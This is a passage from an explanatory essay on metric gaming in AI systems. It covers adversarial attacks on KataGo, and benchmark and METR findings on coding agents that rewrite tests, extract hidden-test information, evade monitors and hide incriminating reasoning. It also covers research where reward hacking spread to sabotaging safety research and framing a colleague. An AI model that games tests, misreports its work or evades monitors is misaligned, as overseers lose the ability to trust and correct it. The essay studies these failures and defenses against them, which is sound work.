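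The adversary loses to amateur Go players. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

KataGo picks its moves using its estimate of who is winning, a metric that stands in for the real result. The fault lay in this estimate, not in the win condition. In the lost games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often just one move before.

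KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defenses. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The second was a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the flaw came from how KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small areas.

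| Defense | Positions searched per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. Rings vary in size, position and what lies inside them, and training against some kinds did not fully protect KataGo against others. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

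The defenses still had some value because they increased the resources needed for an attack. One new adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources compared with finding a new one.

A fixed attack is therefore a weak test of a defense. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and reduced the ring attack's success from 70 to 24 percent. They measured this on 24 games from the original attack, so the result does not show how the design would perform against an adversary trained to beat it.

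Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to favor the defender, partly because an attacker can only make legal moves. Limiting what an attacker can do evidently isn't enough when legal moves can still produce a vast number of positions. The passing rule worked completely because someone could state the flaw it targeted in a sentence and forbid it.

### Coding agents and their tests

The system being optimized can also exploit its own metric. Coding agents provide the best evidence, because automatic tests grade much of their work and an agent can often read or influence those tests.

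*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat. It alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4, for example, a test might require 5, or one test might require 4 and another 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong. Any pass therefore means the agent cheated, usually by changing the tests or writing code tailored to them.

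The benchmark has 103 single-file problems and 349 larger tasks from real software projects. Each comes in two versions, one with a test that requires a wrong value and one with two tests that contradict each other. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the larger tasks but only 2.9 percent of the single-file problems. In the second, it cheated on 54 percent of the larger tasks.

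Small changes to the setup made a large difference to GPT-5's cheating on the versions with contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Single-file | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Larger | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | Larger | 54% | 9% |

Instructions worked well on the small problems but poorly on the realistic ones. The option to stop helped OpenAI's models much more than it helped Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from changing them but not from writing code tailored to them.

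METR found cheating on tasks that could be solved honestly. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. The second set was also harder and used different supporting software, so seeing the scoring function may not explain the whole difference. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intentions, it said no every time. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

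According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, models still cheated in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with its standard setup. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, so the cheating had made the metric nearly useless.

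Newer models misbehave less on some tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent when the prompt discouraged cheating, compared with 45 and 37.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags also cover misbehavior other than gaming tests.

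Fewer flags can mean better behavior or worse detection. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to try. METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehavior might mean models had learned to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra stayed within its authorized limits more reliably, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

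### Whether a cheating agent is an adversary

Gao and colleagues reserved the word "adversarial" for systems that actively manipulate the metric, which includes tampering with tests but not writing overlong answers. The survey of reward hacking by Wang, Tian and colleagues similarly separates systems that exaggerate surface features, such as length or flattery, from those that exploit a judge's weaknesses or alter the tests, logs and tools used to check them.

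The motive is often unclear. o3's answers suggest that it knew its plan was not what the user wanted. But METR points out that models get no reward for their scores on its tests, so the cheating is probably a habit from training. In one ImpossibleBench run, an agent defended wrong code as a way to stay compatible with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

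A designer can ask what will happen after repairing the metric. If chemists correct the misplaced hydrogens in a docking program, the molecules do not adapt. When KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, the attackers found new rings. A coding agent that continues training against a repaired test can also find another flaw, whether or not it has anything like an intention. If a repair can lead to new exploits like these, the designer should plan for an adversary, even if the failure looks extremal.

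METR warns that if developers penalize a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, they also favor any cheating that the monitor misses. It suggests that repairing the scoring function may be more robust, though harder.

An adversary may prefer to exploit the extremal effect because, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes, manipulating a few cases with extreme metric values is easier than manipulating all of them. The adversary in Go only had to reach one kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, and didn't need to outplay it generally.

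### A very simple metric, optimized very hard

Garrabrant suggests the unusual remedy of choosing a metric so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that adversaries have little control over the result. In his example, someone wants a plan for getting to Mars. A complicated search might return a plan that gets there by building a superintelligent AI that also kills the person. If the search looks only for the fastest way to Mars, any plan with a harmful extra step may lose to a faster plan without it.

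He stresses that this plan is the best he has, but not a good one. The fastest trip would probably involve more acceleration than a human body can survive, so the extremal effect would still be fatal.

The idea has other problems in a narrow task. Suppose a supplier's plug-in secretly collects data, which makes the test suite run one second slower than it would with an otherwise identical plug-in. If both plug-ins were available and the timing were exact, a search for the fastest suite would always reject the one that collects data. But if each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the data-collecting plug-in will look faster 44 percent of the time. If it collected data only after the timing ended, it would have no disadvantage. A search for the fastest suite would also favor one that runs no tests.

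Optimizing hard also conflicts with the usual protection against extreme cases, which is to stop early. Optimizing hard is a sensible remedy only if enforced limits already exclude the bad extremes and every harmful addition measurably worsens the score. Buying the cheapest bolts that pass a full inspection might meet both conditions. A simple metric is still useful with gentler optimization, because people can check it more easily.

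### What narrowness does for attackers

Restricting a system's inputs can remove outside adversaries completely. If a mail sorter receives only envelopes that its own company prints, strangers have no way to influence it. Restricting the system's actions helps prevent the system itself from gaming the metric. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the ability to run code gives agents many new ways to solve evaluation tasks by unintended means. An agent that can only choose one of twelve bins has far fewer ways to do this.

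A narrow aim can help an attacker, because a single fixed metric is easier to study. Suppose each wording of a spam message has a 0.5 percent chance of passing a filter. A spammer who can try 20 wordings has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that works, but with 1,000 tries the chance is about 99 percent. The spammer can then reuse that wording until the filter changes. The attack on KataGo depended on the same advantage, since the adversary could play a frozen copy as often as its budget allowed. A limit on how often outsiders can test a system is therefore worth enforcing.

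A general model can game even a small task. GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions on problems that fit in a single file. Cheating learned on one task can also spread to others, so a model may cheat on a narrow task because of its earlier training.

### Secrecy, changing metrics and audits

Garrabrant suggests that keeping a metric secret may work against adversaries that are not superintelligent, such as employees who don't know how their employer evaluates them. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced successful cheating to near zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks, because honest agents use tests to find their mistakes.

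Secrets can also leak. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. An attacker may also be able to practice on a similar system instead. The adversary trained only on KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against another strong program, Leela Zero. Even a success rate that low would be useful to a spammer who sends thousands of messages. It is usually best to hide the particular test cases rather than the goal, since people and agents need to know the goal to pursue it.

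Changing the metric makes an attacker's existing knowledge less useful. Each update to KataGo protected it well against old attacks, but Wang and colleagues got the ring attack working again with about half the computation the original attack had taken. An attacker with little to gain might give up rather than use that much computation. But frequent changes make scores hard to compare over time, and a new metric may have worse flaws than the old one.

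Drawing test cases at random avoids much of this problem. The coding agent's checking program plants the same 50 faults each time, so an agent could learn to preserve only the tests that catch them. Without changing the rule, the designer could write 1,000 faults and draw 50 at random for each session, so that the agent cannot prepare for particular faults. If a change to the suite stops it from catching 5 percent of the 1,000 faults, a draw of 50 has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the missed faults.

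Human audits can catch flaws that nobody anticipated. METR's reviewers inspected unusually high scores and runs that another model had flagged as suspicious. In one set of runs, the flagging model found four cases of cheating and the inspection of high scores found three, with two cases in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 4 × 3/2, or six. The two methods found five between them, so about one case escaped both. These counts are tiny, and subtle cheating would probably escape both methods more often than this estimate suggests.

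Audits can also deter people. Suppose a cheat who is caught loses ten times what a successful cheat gains, and an auditor who examines a case detects cheating 60 percent of the time. Auditing a fraction f of cases makes cheating unprofitable on average when

0.6f × 10 > 1 − 0.6f,

which means auditing at least about 15 percent of cases. The sum does not carry over to an AI system unless its training or instructions make it respond to penalties, and penalties in training may teach it to hide. For a coding agent, the main use of an audit is to find flaws in the tests so that someone can repair them.

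The auditor needs protection from the parties on the designer's list. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. A company that commissions an audit of its coding agent can avoid this problem by letting the auditor publish its conclusions without approval from the team that runs the agent.

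## Tracing scores passed from one component to another

An auditor who inspects only the coding agent can miss problems that begin when other systems use its scores. The company might have one system that decides which test suite needs attention next, and another that learns from past results which changes to propose. Each is a component, a narrow system that receives inputs or scores from some systems and sends its own to others. Splitting a large job into components makes each part easier to specify and test, but risk can build up in the connections between them.

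### Selection adds up across components

Suppose 100 components each compare 100 candidates and report the best one, and another component takes the highest reported score, so the winner is the highest scorer of 10,000 candidates. With goal and noise variances of 1, as before, the winner's average score rises from 3.55 for a single component to 5.45, but its average worth rises only from 1.77 to 2.72.

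If noise is the only problem, the extra selection still improves the result. If the metric also fails at the extremes, it can do harm. The earlier curve R = d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at about 148 candidates, gives these figures:

| Selection | Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| The whole chain | 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

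No component went past the peak, but the chain did, and it lost about a fifth of the gain.

The coding agent's cap of 200 changes per session has the same weakness. A single session has a 33 percent chance of producing a change that only stores old results. If a team runs 50 sessions on the same suite and keeps the fastest result, it compares 10,000 changes without any session exceeding the cap, and it will almost certainly end up with one that saves developers no time.

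Selection doesn't multiply in this way when the components work on separate parts and the company uses every winner. If 100 components each improve a different part of a program, each winner is still the best of 100 candidates. But their reported gains add up to about 355, while their real gains add up to about 177. The errors don't mostly cancel, as they would in 100 ordinary measurements, because each winner was selected partly for a lucky error.

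Changing the metric between stages improves the final choice. If the last component ignores the reported scores and rescores the 100 finalists with a second metric, whose errors are as large as the first's but independent of them, its choice is worth about 2.95 on average instead of 2.72. A false saving also has to score well on both metrics to win.

### Components that overshoot together

Components can also cause harm together when nobody selects among their results. In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, each agent raises its own variable x without seeing the others', and their shared goal improves until the total passes a threshold T:

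G = a + Σx if Σx ≤ T, and G = a − Σx if Σx > T.

With a = 10 and T = 25, the goal reaches 35 if ten components each stop at 2.5. If each continues to 3, its own metric rises by 20%, but the goal falls to −20. Manheim compares this to fishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the entire population collapses once the total catch is too high.

Separate limits prevent this only if they add up to no more than T. Otherwise, something has to keep a running total, as with the agents that shared a $40 payment cap. Manheim warns that quantilization (choosing at random among the better options) can stop an agent from accidentally over-optimizing but doesn't prevent failures caused by interaction between agents.

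Very simple components can interact badly. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one seller always charges 1.3 times the other's price, and the other always charges 0.99 times the first's. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.29, so a $50 book passes $10 million after 49 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

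Components with the same goal can also waste resources by competing. In another of Manheim's models, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. If two components each have a budget of 100 and share a computing cluster in proportion to their bids, each gets half whether both bid 10 or both bid 60, but the higher bids leave less money for using the cluster. A designer can avoid this waste by assigning the shares directly.

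Manheim's other failure modes involve an opponent, who may feed a component false data, hide true data from it, or alter its reward or output. Connections between components make these attacks more valuable, because an attacker who controls one component's output can influence every component that relies on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a later classification, lists cascading security failures among its risks, along with feedback loops and abrupt changes in a whole system's behavior.

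### Scores that acquire new uses

A designer tests a score for one use, but other people may use it for another. Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that rely on a model's output without its developers' knowledge. Engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is at hand, and unless someone restricts access, the model's developers may not find out.

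Even improving a score can then cause harm. Suppose the timing program overstates every saving by 5 seconds, and a scheduler that reads its output has learned to subtract 5. If someone fixes the timing program, the scheduler's estimates become 5 seconds too low. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one component makes the whole system worse.

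Improving one model can make a system that averages several models less accurate. Suppose two models have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, so that their average has an error variance of 0.5. A developer cuts one model's error variance to 0.81, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.6 with the other's. The error variance of the average rises to 0.72, even though the developer's tests of the changed model would show a clear improvement.

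Sometimes a score influences the data that people later use to check it. Manheim describes a system that predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents. The police send more officers there, the officers find more crime, and the developers train the system on the new figures. Sculley and colleagues use the term "hidden feedback loop" for two systems that influence each other through the outside world, such as one that chooses the products on a web page and another that chooses the reviews. Improving either system changes what users click on, which changes the other system's data.

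These patterns are still common. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes undeclared consumers to fast-changing interfaces and to teams that reuse AI components without registering the use. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the patterns as relevant to systems built on language models, but notes that the older list lacks problems such as prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to hijack it.

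Language models depend on other models in ways that are hard to trace. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a program that reads public papers, code and dataset descriptions to find which models helped make a given model. For four releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. Even the original developers did not know about some of them. For Olmo 3, an open model, a single outside model generated some of the answers used in one stage of training and judged answers in another. Olmo 3's training data also included material derived from a test that its developers used to evaluate it.

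The program can find only documented dependencies, so there are probably more than it reports. A dependency isn't necessarily a fault, but when one model both generates the examples and judges the results, its mistakes can enter at both steps, so the second is a poor check on the first. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on another model's scores inherits the judge's blind spots and can learn to exploit them.

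Training on winning results is especially risky. If the company trains a new model on the winning change from each of the coding agent's sessions, about a third of the examples will be false savings, even though these make up only 0.2 percent of all changes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a model could learn to cheat when as little as 1 percent of the examples it imitated contained cheating. Reinforcement learning later revived the cheating, strengthened it and spread it beyond the original kind of task. The company should therefore check winning changes against the goal before anyone trains on them.

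### When a local metric conflicts with the overall goal

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning. In *Sub-optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation pointed out that analysts nearly always solve a small part of a larger problem, so they must choose a criterion for that part. The solution is useful only if the criterion is consistent with the larger goal. In Hitch's example of wartime convoys, large convoys did better than small ones on ships lost and submarines sunk, but they took longer to assemble and unload, so they could deliver less cargo over time.

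In the 2000s, the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in England. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe how some hospitals responded by canceling scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room and by making patients wait in queues of ambulances. Officially, 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been. The emergency department's metric also didn't count the canceled operations. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining several metrics with people's own accounts, because it is harder to game several measures at once.

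Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) gives a more exact account, and also shows when dividing a job helps. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others. A teacher paid for test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Suppose the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all. The best reward per unit of measured effort is then

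B₁ − s × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and s is 0.75, the best reward is 4, although the measured work is worth 10. If B₂ were 14, the best reward would be slightly negative, so the employer should not reward the measured task at all.

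Splitting the job can reduce s to zero. If one worker does only the measured task and someone else does the unmeasured one, the employer can pay the full 10 without drawing effort away from the unmeasured task. Holmström and Milgrom therefore recommend grouping tasks by how easily the employer can measure them. This is a strong argument for narrow components. A company could optimize one component hard for speed and leave the code's readability to another component, which people review without scoring.

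The argument holds only if the two components are actually separate. If they share a computing budget, the one with the measured task may still take resources from the other. If both can edit the same files, the speed component can damage the other's work directly. Enforced limits on resources and write access keep s near zero.

### Training local scores to follow a global one

A designer can also try to build local metrics that agree with the overall result. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) did this for systems made of several language models and other tools. They gave each component its own reward model. To train it, they ran the system up to that component and generated two outputs from the component. They ran the rest of the system several times on each output and trained the reward model to prefer the output with the better average final result.

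Such a reward model goes out of date when other components change. If a later component improves, the same output from an earlier one may lead to a different final result. If an earlier component changes, the later ones receive inputs that their reward models were not trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore kept updating the reward models with small batches of new comparisons, and accepted a change to a component only if the whole system did better on a small validation set.

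They tested the method on five systems. The scores below are out of 100, but each task has its own measure, so scores can't be compared across rows. The last column shows how often the local reward models preferred the output that led to the better final result.

| Task | Before | After | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 24.2 | 85% |
| Answering medical questions | 57.5 | 69.1 | 65% |
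| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 50.5 | 77% |
| Answering questions from several documents | 33.8 | 50.5 | 72% |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 38.9 | 91% |

All five systems improved, whereas DSPy, an existing method for tuning the instructions given to language models, made two of them worse. When Wu and colleagues asked a general language model to judge the components' outputs, it ranked 49.5 percent of pairs correctly, no better than chance. Evidently, judging an output in isolation is a poor way to tell whether it helps the rest of the system.

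The gains are probably smaller than the validation scores suggested. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.7 percent on the validation sets, but the improvements in the table average about 23 percent of the starting scores. The two averages may not cover the same systems. Even so, validation scores usually overstate gains when the same small set of questions also decides which changes to keep.

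Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method reaches a point where no change to a single component would improve the system, but changing two together might still improve it. For example, if one component writes dates with the day first and another reads them that way, switching both to a clearer format could help, but switching only one would break the system.

The local rewards follow the global metric, which may differ from the goal. In the system that answers questions from several documents, the global metric counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and the local reward model learned to score short answers higher. Short answers may suit users who want a name or a date, but not those who want an explanation.

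*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system of many agents trained on a collective reward. Sharing a reward gives the agents less reason to work against one another, but it also means they can all exploit the same flaws in it. Audits before and during training led to 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks. Some tasks leaked their answers. One revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's history.

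### Narrow jobs that share one general model

A company may use one general model for many narrow jobs, such as writing code, checking it and answering customers. Training the model further on one of these jobs can change how it behaves in the others.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks Anthropic had used to train its production models. The models learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

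Several measures helped, including preventing the cheating and training the model to behave safely in more varied situations. The most reliable was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it is much less likely to generalize from cheating to other kinds of bad behavior.

Replications with open models have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four models from two families. All four learned to use the possible cheats when the prompt described them, but only two did when they had just read about the cheats in specially written documents. These two showed misaligned behavior in about 6 to 13 percent of cases, averaged over several tests. Most of this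 came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role, which one model did 65 percent of the time. The largest model's misalignment barely changed when the prompt described the cheats, and decreased when the prompt was combined with the documents.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on problems, based on ImpossibleBench, that a model can pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained on a version with the loopholes closed did not. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat. This supports Anthropic's result, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

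Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behavior. In interviews, the model seemed to accept this idea, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, while theirs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about cheating are therefore weak evidence of how further training will affect it.

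These studies show that cheating learned on a narrow task can spread, but how far depends heavily on the model and the training. The inoculated models kept cheating at their own task, so inoculation doesn't repair the component. If the designer can find the loophole, closing it addresses both the cheating and its spread. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the wider misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it. A reviewer should therefore test the model in each job it performs, with that job's own prompts and tools.

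A company that trains a model on one job can prevent any cheating the model learns there from spreading to other jobs by using separate copies for them. If the company never trains the model, using it for one job doesn't change it for another. But the model's ordinary errors, and any cheating it learned during the original developer's training, will be present in every job.

### Can components check one another?

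Drexler's reply to much of this is that a system made of separate components can include some that criticize the others, and that developers can test and replace each one separately. Several systems can propose answers while others look for faults, much as companies use independent reviewers and teams that simulate attacks. He argues that if the designer arranges the components well, even potentially deceptive ones would have difficulty colluding.

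According to Drexler, collusion is easier when there are few actors, when it can succeed without all of them taking part, and when they share a history and objectives. It is also easier when they interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and know that the others know all this. A designer can reverse each condition by using many different critics, any of which can block a proposal, and by giving each critic only the information it needs and no memory of earlier cases. Drexler points out that ordinary engineering already favors most of these choices.

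His argument is persuasive for components that really differ, but much less so for several copies of one general model with different instructions, because the copies share a history and probably many errors. Suppose a component makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of cases, and a checker would make the same mistake in 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both fail in 0.25 percent of cases. If their errors correlate at 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading judges, both fail in about 2.9 percent of cases, nearly twelve times as often, even without collusion.

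Letting any critic block a proposal also means that more good proposals are rejected. If each of ten critics wrongly rejects 5 percent of good proposals, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 40 percent. The company could send disputed proposals to a person instead of discarding them, but that adds review work. Where an exact test is available, such as the planted faults, it makes a better critic than another language model because its errors are likely to be different.

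Drexler warns that connected narrow services might develop unintended behavior resembling that of a single agent, and he calls for further study of how to avoid it. His reply gives designers good reasons to build independent checks, but they still have to verify that those checks are independent.

### Auditing the connections

An audit can start with a list of every score that one component passes to another or to a person. For each one, the reviewer records what its designer meant it for, who uses it, how much selection people and systems have applied to it, and which measurement of the goal would reveal a failure. For the company with the coding agent, the list might look like this:

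| Score | Intended use | Actual users | Total selection | End-to-end check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite's running time | Ranking the changes within a session | The agent, a team that keeps the best of 50 sessions, and a model trained on the winners | 200 × 50 = 10,000 | Minutes until developers discover a fault |
| Planted faults caught | Rejecting changes that weaken the suite | The checking program, and a manager who compares teams | 10,000, since every change takes this test | Share of real faults that escape the suite |
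| Readability grade from a language model | Flagging code for a person to review | The reviewers, and a second agent that keeps the best-graded of 30 drafts | 30 | Time a new developer needs to make a correct edit |

The third column is the hardest to fill in, because the designer may not know all the users. Access logs will reveal some of them. Requiring each user to have its own access key is more reliable, because nobody can then read a score without appearing on the list. Sculley and colleagues also suggest giving users a fixed version of a signal until someone has checked the new one. This protects them from sudden changes, though a fixed version can go out of date.

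When one component uses the same score to choose among another's winners, the reviewer multiplies the number of candidates at each stage to get the total selection. The reviewer doesn't multiply the 10,000 changes by the second agent's 30 drafts, because that agent uses a different score for a different job. The reviewer then compares each total with the stopping point that the designer measured. If a total exceeds it, switching to a different metric for the final choice is usually easier than lowering every component's cap, which may be impractical. For example, keeping the chain of 50 sessions within 200 changes would leave only four changes per session.

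The reviewer also has to measure how well the whole system achieves its goal, ideally by giving its results to a random half of the users. If performance has declined, the company can restore the earlier version of one component at a time to find the cause. With ten components, this takes ten comparisons. This method can miss a failure that two components cause together, so the reviewer should also test pairs that exchange scores directly.

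Whenever a component changes, the reviewer should check whether the local scores still agree with the final result. One way is to take 100 pairs of outputs from the component, run the rest of the system on both outputs in each pair, and count how often the output with the higher local score leads to the better result. If the true rate is 78 percent, the average in the *Optimas* experiments, a sample of 100 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 60 percent, but an apparent fall to 74 percent could easily be due to chance.
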